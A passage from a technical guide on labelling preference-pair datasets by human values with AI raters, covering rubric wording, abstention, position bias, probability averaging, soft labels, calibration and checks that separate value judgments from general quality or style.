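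A definition can also be too general. Buyl and colleagues expect more specific principles to conflict less often, but to leave more pairs on which no principle favours either response. A rater comparing two replies to a question about a spreadsheet formula will probably choose the friendlier one if benevolence is defined as "caring about people", but will abstain if it is defined as recommending that the user help someone close to them. The general definition produces more labels, but the extra ones mostly measure friendliness. The specific definition is better for value-conditioned labels, even though it means finding more pairs.

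### One value or several, a choice or a score

Buyl et al. and Liu et al. have the rater judge one value at a time. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have their rater score a response on all nineteen values in a single call. This takes far fewer calls, but the scores may affect one another. A rater that has just chosen response A for benevolence might choose B for security to balance its choices, or favour A for every value. Separate calls at least keep the rater's earlier answers out of its context.

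Long lists also lead raters to find too many values. To keep the AI raters from attributing values that were only indirectly related, Poole and Jahanbakhsh allowed one primary value and at most four secondary values when labelling each side of their test scenarios, and treated the rest as absent.

The two approaches can be combined. One call would screen the pair for relevant values, and the rater would then compare the responses on each of those values separately. If five values were relevant to a typical pair, the 22 million judgments that Liu and colleagues needed would fall to about 2 million. However, a value that the screening call misses gets no label, so the screen should keep any value that might be relevant.

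The other choice is between comparing two responses directly and scoring each one separately. Scores distinguish a pair in which both responses are highly benevolent from one in which neither is, and they let a developer compare ten responses with ten scores instead of 45 pairwise judgments. Han and colleagues use five labels for single responses, from "Strongly Opposes" through "Neutral" to "Strongly Aligns", so their scale can also show that a response works against a value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's six-point scale can't separate opposition from indifference, because its lowest point, "not like this concept at all", covers both.

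A score for a single response partly reflects the question. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to increase their salary, and the answer suggests getting certified, negotiating and seeking promotion. The answer counts as expressing the value of achievement, as almost any useful answer to that question would. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same question, so the question's influence mostly cancels out when they are compared.

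People also find a little of every value in a text. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's human raters scored responses on some values that a classifier had judged irrelevant to the scenario. The average score was still 3.2 out of 6, where 3 means that the response places a little emphasis on the value. The average was 4.6 for values that the prompt had targeted. A developer who treats any score above 1 as a sign of the value will therefore label far too many responses as expressing it.

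Similar responses are hard to tell apart by scoring each one separately. Liu and colleagues illustrate their labelling prompt with two responses to a user who asks whether Darwin or Shakespeare is a music artist. Both correctly say that neither is, but only one adds that Shakespeare's works often involve music. The value being labelled is giving accurate overall impressions, including relevant context. The two responses could easily get the same score if scored separately, while a direct comparison draws attention to the extra sentence. Scores work better when the responses differ sharply. Poole and Jahanbakhsh made about 137 training pairs per value from scenarios in which one side strongly expressed the value and the other didn't. Many pairs in existing preference datasets are more alike than these, so direct comparison is the better default for labelling those datasets.

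### Ties, abstentions and examples

The rubric should allow abstention, because many pairs have nothing to do with a given value. Buyl and colleagues allow it partly because a language model's preference is often unclear, and leaving out those cases makes their measurements more robust.

A rater may choose one of the responses even when NA fits better. In one conversation from Buyl and colleagues, a user remarks that some people will always be rich and others poor. One response explains the difference between unequal wealth and unequal opportunity, and the other asks whether the user thinks a class hierarchy is natural. GPT-4o judged that the second adhered better to the principle about professional advice. NA would have been more sensible, because the user hadn't asked for professional advice.

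The threshold for choosing a response also affects how often raters abstain. In the adherence template, raters should answer NA if neither response "clearly" adheres more or if the principle is irrelevant. Han and colleagues use a stricter threshold, under which raters choose a response only if it expresses the value "clearly and meaningfully more". They reserve "tie" for responses that express the value to a similar degree, so no answer fits when one response expresses it slightly but noticeably more. Most raters will probably call this a tie, but the rubric should include a rule for it.

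A rubric can also offer both "tie", for responses that do equally well on a relevant value, and "NA", for requests where the value is irrelevant. This adds little work and shows how often each value is relevant in a dataset. The developer can still convert both labels to 0 before training.

Buyl and colleagues' prompt contains no worked examples, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh's has a place for them. Examples are most useful for cases that are hard to picture from the definition alone, such as a kind message that recommends an unkind act. A set of examples for labelling pairs should include at least one win for A, one win for B and one abstention, so that the rater doesn't learn to favour a letter. Each example also has to fit the definition, which Rakshit and colleagues' example about compromising with a spouse does not.

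### How much the wording changes the labels

Yao and colleagues' labels and Rakshit and colleagues' answers both varied with the wording of the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the effect of a single clause in a prompt for writing advice. The full prompt named the values to prioritise and, in a second clause, the values that mattered less to the user. Without the second clause, the rank correlation between the user's values and those expressed in the advice fell from 0.36 to 0.30. The model was writing advice, not labelling it, so this result shows only that one clause can matter, and the effect on labels could be much larger or smaller.

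Han and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write many versions of each definition so that their prompts for expressing a value would not depend on one wording. A developer can use the same method to measure the effect of wording on labels, by writing ten versions of the rubric, labelling a few hundred pairs with each, and counting how often the labels change. Changes from A to B matter more than changes from A to NA, because they mean that the wording decides which response wins, while a change to NA may only reflect a stricter threshold.

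Someone has to read the ten versions first, because paraphrasing can change the meaning. Han and colleagues' full definition limits benevolence to people with whom one is in frequent personal contact, but their one-line summary, concern for the welfare of others, would include strangers. If labels change between those two versions, the rater may have correctly followed two different definitions.

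### Two rubrics and their repairs

A first attempt at a rubric for benevolence might look like this:

> You are an expert in human values. Which response is more benevolent? Answer A or B.

In the earlier example about the sister on the sofa, many raters would choose the warm message asking her to leave, because "benevolent" suggests a kind tone. On the spreadsheet question they would have to choose something, and would probably pick the friendlier reply. Inserting the definition from the previous section, "recommending what most helps a specific person close to the user", solves part of the problem. But "what most helps" invites the rater to predict outcomes, which in the bakery case would favour the response that never considers the friend. The repaired version avoids this:

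> Judge the two responses to the user's message by this principle alone: the AI should prioritize recommending that the user act for the good of a specific person close to them. Go by what each response recommends and why. Do not count a kind tone, or naming or praising the principle. Ignore whether the advice would work and whether you agree with it. A response that recommends acting against such a person follows the principle less than one that leaves them out. Answer A or B if that response clearly follows the principle more. Answer TIE if neither clearly does. Answer NA if the principle has no bearing on the request. Give only the answer.

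With this rubric, the label for the sister pair is the curt response that lets her stay, and the label for the bakery pair is the response that urges the user to help. The spreadsheet pair is labelled NA.

For security, a developer might start from the textbook definition that Han and colleagues use:

> Which response better promotes security, meaning the safety, harmony and stability of society, of relationships and of self? Answer A, B or NA.

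This has the flood problem from the previous section, since one response can protect the town and the other the user. The word "harmony" adds another. Refusing to join the bakery could strain a friendship, so a rater might give the security label to the response that tells the user to give up a safe salary. "Promotes" again calls for a prediction, and a response could win by adding warnings to reckless advice. A repaired rubric for personal security could read:

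> Read the user's message and the two responses. Judge which response better follows this principle, and use no other criterion: the AI should prioritize steering the user towards the option that lowers the user's own risk of harm or loss. Go by what each response recommends and why, and judge risks only from the facts in the conversation. A warning attached to a risky recommendation does not count, and neither does naming or praising the value. Ignore whether you agree with the advice. A response that steers the user towards a riskier option follows the principle less than one that does not mention risk. Answer A or B if one response clearly follows the principle more, TIE if neither clearly does, or NA if the principle is not relevant to the request. Give only the answer.

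Judging security requires some prediction, because advice to put one's savings into a failing bank isn't secure even if the response calls the bank safe. The repaired rubric therefore lets the rater judge risks, but only from what the conversation contains, so that two raters at least work from the same facts. It favours driving out of the flooded town over filling sandbags, and keeping the job over joining the bakery. Societal security needs a separate rubric, which would favour filling sandbags.

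## Running an AI rater over many pairs and many values

Once the rubric is ready, a developer labels the dataset by asking an AI rater the same question about every pair for every value. The rater is a language model, so it gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probabilities of the answers A, B and NA show how close the decision was, and the developer can use them to discard doubtful labels.

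### The procedure

For each pair and each value:

1. Fill the template with the user's message, the value definition and the two responses.
2. Run the model up to the point where it would answer and read the probabilities of A, B and NA. Divide each by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Swap the two responses and repeat. Then exchange the probabilities of the two letters, so that A again means the original Response A.
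4. Average the two results for each answer.
5. Subtract the average for B from the average for A. The sign shows which response fits the value better, and the size is the margin.
6. If the margin reaches a chosen threshold, keep the pair with a hard label (A or B). If not, drop the pair or give it a soft label, which records how strongly the rater leaned towards one response.

Suppose an AI rater judges the bakery pair for benevolence, with these invented results:

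| | A | B | NA | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Swapped order, mapped back | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a developer who used only the original order would keep this pair, because its margin in that order is 0.60. The averaged margin is 0.35, so the full procedure drops the pair or gives it a soft label. Comparing only the letters would not have revealed the difference in margin, because A was the most likely answer both times.

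Subtracting the scores before averaging gives the same result as averaging first, provided the differences keep their signs. If a rater always gives 0.80 to the first response and 0.10 to the second, A minus B is 0.70 when A comes first and −0.70 when B does. The average margin is then 0, which is correct because the rater responds only to order. Without the signs, the average would be 0.70.

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, a margin of 0.5 means that the winner has at least 0.50 and the loser at most 0.25. When the margin is near 0, the rater may have found the value irrelevant (A 0.06, B 0.04, NA 0.90) or the two responses hard to separate (A 0.48, B 0.46, NA 0.06). All three probabilities are worth storing, since the margin alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

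### Reading the probabilities

A and B are normally single tokens, but some models split NA into two. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) gives a general solution. If each label is a single, distinct token, a developer can read the probabilities directly from the model's next-token output. For labels that are longer or begin alike, the method arranges the tokens in a tree and runs the model several times to cover the branches. Developers can mostly avoid the extra runs by choosing labels that begin differently, such as A, B, TIE and NA.

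Buyl and colleagues used only the most likely answer, which reduces the three probabilities to 1, −1 or 0. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with averaging the probabilities. They ran AI raters in both orders on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs for which the preferred response is known. Averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing between two responses from 89.7 to 90.5 percent, and that of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, from 58.9 to 68.6 percent. When the top answers in the two orders disagree, the result is a tie, but the probabilities still show which way the rater leaned.

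Those figures are for raters that answered without explaining their choice. The probabilities are far less useful when the rater explains first. Wang and colleagues found that the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.065 to 0.002 when the model reasoned before answering. Because the answer is already fixed by the end of the reasoning, nearly every pair would have a margin close to 1, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove almost nothing. Many newer models reason by default, so a developer may have to turn reasoning off.

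Weaker raters often need to reason before answering, though. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74.2 to 68.6 percent, even with averaged probabilities. The models in this experiment date from 2024, and a current model of the same size may do better without reasoning. A stronger rater that answers directly is probably a better choice than a weak one that reasons.

Some companies don't give customers access to token probabilities. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) suggests either asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers, or asking the model to state its preference as a number. Repetition is expensive and imprecise. If the true probability of an answer is 0.70, an estimate from ten repeats has a standard error of about 0.14, which is large when the true value is only 0.20 above a threshold of 0.5.

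### Which response comes first

AI raters often favour a response because of its position. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured across 1,120 pairs how often swapping the order of the two answers led to an inconsistent verdict. The rate was 76.2 percent for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4 percent for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 25.3 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

These are small models, but newer ones also show position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted order-dependent verdicts on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, the older GPT-4o-mini had 329, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 had 908. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of its 908 cases and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, choosing the second in 68 cases and the first in 38. A developer therefore has to measure the bias of the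 specific rater they use.

None of these tests asked raters to judge by a stated value. *DIAL* (2026) notes that sensitivity to order also depends on the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Many comparisons by a stated value are difficult, because two responses that differ clearly in quality may barely differ in a value such as neutral terminology. Position bias could therefore be worse for such values than the published rates suggest, but nobody appears to have measured this.

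Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, and the benefit depends on the rater. *LCES* (2025) had language models compare student essays in pairs, then used the comparisons to score each essay. Mistral-7B reversed its choice on 51.4 percent of the pairs from one essay collection when the order was swapped. Correcting for order raised the agreement between its scores and human scores from 0.510 to 0.536, where 1 is perfect. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement fell slightly, from 0.664 to 0.658. These results probably understate the benefit for preference labels. An essay's score combines many comparisons, so errors from order can partly cancel out, but a preference pair has only one label for each value.

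Choosing the order at random for each pair and judging it once takes less compute, as in the sample code in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). Neither response then has a systematic advantage over a whole dataset, but individual labels remain unreliable. The pair in the worked example would pass the threshold in one order and fail in the other, so the random order would decide whether it entered the training data.

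Another option is to estimate the bias and subtract it. As *DIAL* points out, the Bradley-Terry formula can include a term for order:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + b), when A comes first

Here b is positive if the rater favours the first response, and its sign in the formula flips when B comes first. In the worked example, the odds of A against B are 7 to 1 in the original order and 9 to 7 in the swapped order. Both results fit underlying odds of 3 to 1, multiplied by 7/3 when A comes first and divided by 7/3 when A comes second. A developer could estimate b from a few thousand pairs judged both ways, then judge the rest in one order and correct the results. But a single value of b will overcorrect some pairs and undercorrect others, since the bias depends on how hard the comparison is.

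Liu and colleagues describe one set of three probabilities for each pair and value. They don't mention swapping the responses or how they decided which one to call A. This could matter a lot for HH-RLHF, one of the datasets they labelled, because it stores the response the human rater preferred as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". If a program always presents the chosen response as A, an AI rater biased towards the first response will tend to favour the one the human preferred, whichever value it is judging. Randomizing the order would prevent this without requiring extra ratings.

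### What one large run produced

The rater in that run was Qwen-3.6-27B, a model with publicly available weights. Liu and colleagues gave it English-language pairs from six public preference datasets, with one pair per prompt. The table shows how many pairs reached the relevance threshold, a margin of 0.5, on at least one value.

| Dataset | Pairs judged | Relevant to at least one value | Share |
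|---|---|---|---|
| Community-Alignment | 126,688 | 104,199 | 82.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 49,462 | 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | 56,795 | 92.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 42,537 | 36,778 | 86.5% |
| WildFeedback | 20,181 | 18,991 | 94.1% |
| HelpSteer 2 | 10,162 | 9,152 | 90.1% |
| Total | 334,610 | 275,377 | 82.3% |

You can infer very little about any one value from the overall share of 82.3 percent. If the 275,377 relevant pairs had been spread evenly, each of the 66 values would have had more than 4,000. Only 49 values reached 4,000, because some were relevant to far fewer pairs than others. The published counts don't include the yield for each value, which a developer would need for planning. For a value that is relevant to 1 percent of pairs, collecting 4,000 examples takes about 400,000 pairs.

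Mistakes can also inflate the overall share. Suppose the rater wrongly gives a margin of 0.5 or more for 1 percent of the values that are irrelevant to a pair, and that these mistakes are independent. A pair with no connection to any of the 66 values would then have a 48 percent chance of counting as relevant to at least one (1 − 0.99^66). A longer list of values would inflate the share further. Nobody knows the error rate in this run, and mistakes about similar values probably occur together, which would make the effect smaller. A developer can estimate the error rate by having people check a sample of the pairs that pass for each value.

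### Cost and cheaper designs

Judging each pair in both orders would double the run's 22.1 million judgments to about 44.2 million. If a prompt averages 660 tokens, the model reads about 14.6 billion tokens in the single-order run. The output is negligible because each answer is a letter or two.

Much of that reading is repeated, because the same two responses appear in 66 prompts. Software for running language models can often reuse its work on an opening passage that several prompts share. Liu and colleagues' template puts the principle before the responses, so the prompts for different values differ before the responses begin. If the message and responses take up 600 tokens and the principle and question 60, judging a pair on all 66 values takes 43,560 tokens when the model reads everything each time. Moving the principle to the end reduces this to 4,560, because the model reads the pair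 only once. The move could change the labels, so a developer should first compare the two versions on a few hundred pairs.

The screening call suggested in the previous section reduces the number of judgments. If it leaves five values per pair and the rater judges each in both orders, the dataset takes 3.7 million calls, compared with 44.2 million for the full procedure.

Liu and colleagues wrote a prompt that could be adapted for this. They used it to find ordinary training examples that had nothing to do with any of their 66 values, by asking Qwen-3.6-27B which of the values were present in each example. They told the model that an empty list is often correct and that it shouldn't stretch a value to fit, and they asked for up to 20 words of evidence for each value it named. A screen for preference pairs would have to show both responses and have the model name values more readily. Running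 the full procedure on a random 1 percent of pairs would show what the screen misses, and would take about 440,000 judgments.

A developer can also run the second order only on pairs that still have a realistic chance of passing. To reach an averaged margin of 0.5, a pair with a margin of 0.2 in one order needs at least 0.8 in the other. Skipping the second order whenever the first margin is below 0.2 loses only the few passing pairs whose margins differ by more than 0.6 between orders. If one judgment in 20 reached 0.2, the total would be 23.2 million judgments, 5% more than for a single order.

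For very large datasets, a developer can have a strong model label a sample and train a smaller one to label the rest. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which Gemini-2.5-Flash supplied labels for tuning other raters. The training data included a second copy of every pair with the responses swapped and the label reversed, which discourages the new rater from relying on position. The smaller rater will still learn the strong model's other mistakes, and the sample may contain too few examples of rare values for it to learn them.

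### Hard labels, soft labels and the threshold

A hard label treats a pair with a margin of 0.51 exactly like one with a margin of 0.99. A soft label q is the probability, between 0 and 1, that A fits the value better. The reward model then minimises

−q log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

With q = 1, this is the ordinary loss for a pair in which A wins, and it keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's. With q = 0.675, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 0.73 higher than B's, and a larger gap raises it. The soft label therefore sets a target for the gap between the two scores.

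A developer can calculate q by splitting the NA probability equally between the two responses. This makes q equal to (1 + d)/2, where d is the averaged difference between the probabilities of A and B. The worked example therefore has a soft label of 0.675, and a margin of 0.5 in favour of A corresponds to 0.75. Ignoring NA and using A's share of the probability for A and B would exaggerate weak preferences. If the rater gives A 0.10, B 0.02 and NA 0.88, A's share is 0.83 even though the rater nearly abstained, whereas splitting NA gives 0.54.

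Splitting the NA probability between the two responses makes sense when the rater sees a tie, because the two scores should then be close. It is less clearly right when the value is irrelevant to the pair, because hundreds of thousands of such pairs with labels near 0.5 would dominate the training data while teaching the model little about the value. Dropping pairs with a high NA probability and using soft labels for the rest avoids this.

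The published evidence for soft labels comes from a related task. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used eight AI judges to estimate how human raters would rank chatbots. Soft labels gave more accurate estimates than hard ones at every amount of data tested, with the largest advantage when data was scarce. That is encouraging for rare values, but estimating one score for each chatbot is much simpler than training a reward model on thousands of prompts.

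Soft labels are reliable only if the rater's probabilities are well calibrated. This means that among pairs with q near 0.8, people applying the same rubric choose A about 80 percent of the time. If people choose A only 65 percent of the time, the rater is overconfident, and its soft labels will push scores too far apart. A common correction, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and c, to a set of human labels and replaces q with sigmoid(a × log(q / (1 − q)) + c). After averaging over both orders, it doesn't matter which response is called A, so c can be set to 0 and only a needs to be estimated.

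*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several corrections for the combined scores of AI judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. More flexible methods tended to overfit the calibration data when there were only a few distinct scores. This could happen with a rater that reasons before answering, since it may give nearly every pair a probability close to 0 or 1. Correcting each value separately would require human labels for every value (at 200 labels each, 66 values would need 13,200), so a developer may have to use one correction for a group of similar values.

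Calibration affects hard labels too, because an overconfident rater will push more doubtful pairs past any threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 means the winner needs a probability of at least 0.80 and the loser can have at most 0.10. Fewer of the labels that are left should be wrong, but rare values may end up with too few pairs to train on. The remaining pairs will also be the most obvious ones. For benevolence, they might mostly contrast helping a friend with abandoning him, and a model trained on them may learn little about choosing between two reasonable ways to help.

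The same threshold can also be strict for one value and lenient for another. A rater will usually be more certain about which response has less padding than about which gives more weight to reversible outcomes, so a margin of 0.5 will remove more pairs for reversibility. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 for all 66 values and don't report results for other thresholds. A developer can instead choose a threshold for each value by having people check about 50 pairs in each band of margins (0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.5 and so on) and setting it at the bottom of the lowest band where they still agree with the rater often enough.

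## Testing whether the label follows the value or general quality

An AI rater can confidently pick the same response in both presentation orders and still ignore the value in the rubric. When asked which response follows a principle about benevolence, it may pick the one that is longer, warmer or better written. It will then pick the same response for security and for tradition, so the labels for different values will be nearly identical. A model trained on any of these labels would learn roughly what it would from generic preference labels.

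Suppose Response A in the bakery pair is one blunt line telling the user to go and help, while Response B is three careful paragraphs about keeping the job. Response A should still get the benevolence label. A rater that follows general quality instead of the value will give Response B both labels, probably by a wide margin.

### Five checks

A developer can look for this problem by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the labels change as they should.

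| Check | Result if the rubric works | Sign of trouble | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the value and keep the pair | The label reverses where the two values favour different responses | The same response wins under both | Published, mostly for criteria other than values |
| Ask for the least instead of the most | A and B swap, and abstentions stay | The same response wins both times | Published for overall quality; a suggestion for single values |
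| Compare with the generic label | Agreement differs from value to value | Agreement is high for every value | Published for whole datasets; a suggestion as a value-by-value test |
| Ask about an irrelevant value | Nearly every answer is NA | The better response wins | A suggestion, with one published relative |
| Match or swap length and style | The label stays with the same advice | The label moves with the style | Published for user profiles; a suggestion for single values |

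All five checks need labels averaged over both response orders, because a rater that tends to answer A will also give a pair the same label for different values.

### Pairs that reverse with the criterion

The most direct check uses pairs of responses where changing the criterion should change the winner. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a large dataset of such pairs in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, and report that no public dataset of this kind existed when they began. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompts, criteria and responses. In one example, a user wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours nutritional facts and history, the other favours the economic impact on the food industry, and each response fits a different criterion. There is no right answer without a criterion, so a rater that ignores it will be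 right about half the time. People who checked 100 samples agreed with the intended answer on 97.

Pitis and colleagues also tested raters on Preference Bench, an older dataset with stated criteria. The table shows how often four of their models agreed with each dataset's labels, in percent. For the last two columns, they replaced the criterion with an instruction to reward bad responses or to rate at random.

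| Model | Reversal pairs, no criterion | Reversal pairs, with criterion | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, with criterion | Told to reward bad responses (lower is better) | Told to rate at random (50 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 30.9 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 51.6 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 30.8 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 49.4 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 73.8 |
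| Prometheus-2 7B | 50.3 | 79.9 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 71.1 | 87.6 |

Preference Bench is a poor test of whether a rater follows a criterion, because the same response usually wins without one. Prometheus-2, a model trained to rate by stated criteria, scored 95 percent on it with or without the criterion. A developer who measures how accurately a rater labels by a stated value should therefore repeat the test with the value removed. If accuracy barely falls, the test pairs can't show that the rater used the value.

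Accuracy also makes reversal tests look easier than they are. Suppose a rater judges every pair under both criteria and never gets both judgments wrong. At 90 percent accuracy, it fails to reverse its choice on one pair in five, because each failure adds one error in two judgments. Counting reversals per pair is better.

These results probably overstate how well the same models would label responses by a stated value. Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the comparisons easy once the rater knew the criterion, and most of their criteria name concrete features of a text. When they replaced the criterion with a short story about the user's situation, from which the rater had to work out what mattered, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 90.1 to 74.8 percent. A rater given a vague definition of a value has to do similar work. But these models are from 2024, and current ones may do better.

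Training on reversal pairs improves accuracy. When Pitis and colleagues trained a 7B Mistral reward model on a mixture that included them, its accuracy rose from 86.7 to 98.5 percent on new reversal pairs and from 67.9 to 78.7 percent on a dataset from other researchers.

Two later benchmarks also test whether a reward model follows a stated principle, but neither requires the winner to reverse. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about the logic, content, structure, style and tone of a text, and set 50 aside for testing. Ten language models wrote responses meant to follow each principle, four others ranked the results, and two people checked every ranking. Both people accepted 1,002 rankings, which amount to 31,806 pairs. Existing reward models adapted poorly to the new principles. Some of the pairs may still reward general quality, since a stronger model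 is likely to follow a principle better and write a better response.

*RLBFF* (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs of responses. For each pair, three people agreed that one response met a principle and the other didn't. Most of the principles concern faults such as incorrect information, missing information and repetition. The response without the fault will usually be better overall, so a rater could score well by picking the better response and ignoring the principle. Neither benchmark covers personal values such as benevolence, so a developer who wants reversal pairs for them will probably have to collect them.

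### The opposite, the generic and the irrelevant

A rater can pass one check and fail another. Llama 3 Instruct 8B chose correctly on 85 percent of the reversal pairs, so it could use a criterion. But when Pitis and colleagues told it to rate poor responses higher, it still agreed with the original labels 86.5 percent of the time, almost as often as with the ordinary criterion. It apparently followed a criterion when both responses were decent, but ignored one that favored poor responses. This matters for values such as hedonism and power, because the response that fits them best may well be worse advice.

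For a single value, a developer can change "follows the principle more" to "follows the principle less" in the rubric and label the same pairs again. The bakery pair should change from A to B for benevolence, and the spreadsheet pair should stay NA. If the A and B labels don't change, the rater is ignoring part of the instruction or can't handle the negation. Swapped labels don't rule out that the rater is judging general quality, because a rater that treats "more benevolent" as "better" could easily treat "less benevolent" as "worse".

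To compare value labels with generic ones, the developer also asks the same rater which response in each pair is better overall. The developer then calculates, for each value, how often the two labels match on pairs where the rater chose A or B for both. Matches of 70 percent for benevolence, 62 for security and 45 for hedonism would suggest that the rater distinguishes the values. Matches of 93, 94 and 92 percent would suggest that the rater is judging overall quality each time, but wouldn't prove it, because some datasets contain many pairs in which one response is worse in every respect. Buyl and colleagues found a near-perfect match between GPT-4o's generic preferences and the consensus of its principle labels. This could mean that GPT-4o weighed the principles faithfully or that it made the same overall judgment each time.

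With many values, comparing their labels with one another is also useful. If labels for opposite values on Schwartz's circle match about as often as labels for neighbouring values, the rater is probably using something that all the values share.

Testing with an irrelevant value removes the ambiguity, because a correct rater has no reason to prefer either response. A developer could take 200 pairs about spreadsheet formulas and ask which response better follows the definition of tradition. Nearly all the answers should be NA. If 40 aren't, and 34 of those match the generic label, the rater is choosing by general quality instead. The developer can also count how many of the 40 would pass the margin threshold to estimate how many false labels the full run will produce for that value.

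The closest published test is an instruction to rate at random, but Pitis and colleagues combined it with an instruction that the response should be nonsensical, which makes the results harder to interpret. Llama 3 Instruct 70B agreed with the original labels only 28.9 percent of the time, perhaps because it chose the response that made less sense. Prometheus-2's 87.6 percent agreement is much easier to interpret, since the model evidently kept choosing the better response. None of these models had the option to abstain.

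### Separating values from style

Length and style are the easiest parts of general quality to test, because a developer can change them without changing the advice. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale. It took its values from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family and politics in many countries. Respondents' answers place them on two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The paper combined each of 18 value profiles of real respondents with 16 sets of style preferences, which gave 288 simulated users.

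They then matched 24 survey statements with questions that people had asked chatbots, such as "Should I believe in God?" GPT-4o wrote two responses to each question, one closer to the survey statement and one further from it. It also rewrote every response to be long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold, changing one feature at a time. Each question has six pairs of responses per feature. Four pairs compare the two stances in every combination of styles, so that, for length, each stance appears in the longer response as often as in the shorter one. The other two pairs have the same stance and differ only in style. Across all users, this makes 165,888 comparisons.

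Ghate and colleagues tested whether models could choose the response that a given user would prefer. They used four language models as AI raters (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two trained reward models (Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Qwen-3-8B). The best rater's accuracy rose from 42 percent without a profile of the user to about 75 percent with the full profile, which contained about 200 statements about the user's values and four about style. Telling the rater to put values before style helped, as did letting it reason before choosing. On the pairs that varied confidence, GPT-4.1-Mini scored 66.4 percent with the full profile alone, 67.3 percent with the added instruction, and 73.5 percent with both the instruction and reasoning. With the full profile and no stated priority, Skywork-Qwen-3-8B scored about 63 percent and Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B about 57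 percent.

When the profile contained only the relevant preferences, accuracy exceeded 99 percent, partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes in this condition. Even so, the fall to 75 percent shows how much irrelevant values can reduce a rater's accuracy. A rubric with one definition is much more like the short profile than the long one, which is a good reason to judge one value at a time.

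In some pairs, one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When the prompt gave neither priority, all six models chose style more often than values. On average they chose style roughly two times in three, a gap of about 33 percentage points. The gap was largest for Skywork-Qwen-3-8B, at 46.6 points. The lean towards style remained when Ghate and colleagues gave the models four statements of each kind, so the long list of values wasn't the reason for it.

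This doesn't mean that a rater will ignore a value rubric two times in three. The profiles stated the users' style preferences, so a model that chose by style was still following part of its instructions, whereas a value rubric tells the rater to disregard style. The styles also differed more than the values did. Long responses averaged 218 words and short ones 49, while the response further from the user's values was sometimes only neutral, for instance on abortion. When three annotators checked 200 responses, they agreed on the intended style 98.8 percent of the time and on the intended value 84.4 percent of the time. The models may have followed style because it was easier to see than the values, as it is in most real pairs.

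Ghate and colleagues also measured which styles the models chose without a profile. Most preferred long, difficult and cold responses, although Gemini-2.5-Flash preferred short ones. A developer therefore has to measure the bias of the rater in use and can't assume that it favours warmth or length. The models also favoured secular responses over traditional ones. Matching style can't remove that bias, so the developer has to check labels for tradition separately, on pairs where the traditional response should be chosen.

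A developer can run the style check on existing pairs by having a language model write a long and a short version of each response. For the bakery pair, the rater compares a long A with a short B, then a short A with a long B, and should choose A for benevolence both times. The rewrites should keep the original recommendation and reasons, and someone has to read a sample of them because length and content are hard to separate. Ghate and colleagues' prompt for long versions asked for more examples and supporting details, and a response with three more reasons to help the friend arguably does express more benevolence.

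Style is sometimes part of the value. If the value is avoiding unnecessary padding, a developer who matched the lengths of two responses could remove the difference that the label should record. Liu and colleagues' list also includes answering well-established factual questions clearly and without unnecessary hedging, so confidence has to vary between the responses compared on that value. For such values, a developer can still match features that the definition doesn't mention, such as warmth.

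### Surface features that accompany a value

A rater that passes every check can still produce a misleading dataset. If the more benevolent response is also the longer one in most pairs, length predicts the winner almost as well as benevolence does. A model trained only on which response won may then learn to favor length, even if every label is correct.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models infer from choices like these. Its eleven values were five of Schwartz's, including benevolence and security, and six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross. The benchmark paired them with surface preferences that people had rated as shallow, such as formal or informal language. Each prompt showed 5, 20 or 40 choices in which one user always picked the option with the same value and the same surface feature. For instance, a user might always prefer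 an AI agent that avoids harm and adapts to its user over one that corrects past errors and never changes its manner. The last question swapped the surface features, offering an agent that avoids harm but never changes its manner and one that corrects past errors but adapts to its user.

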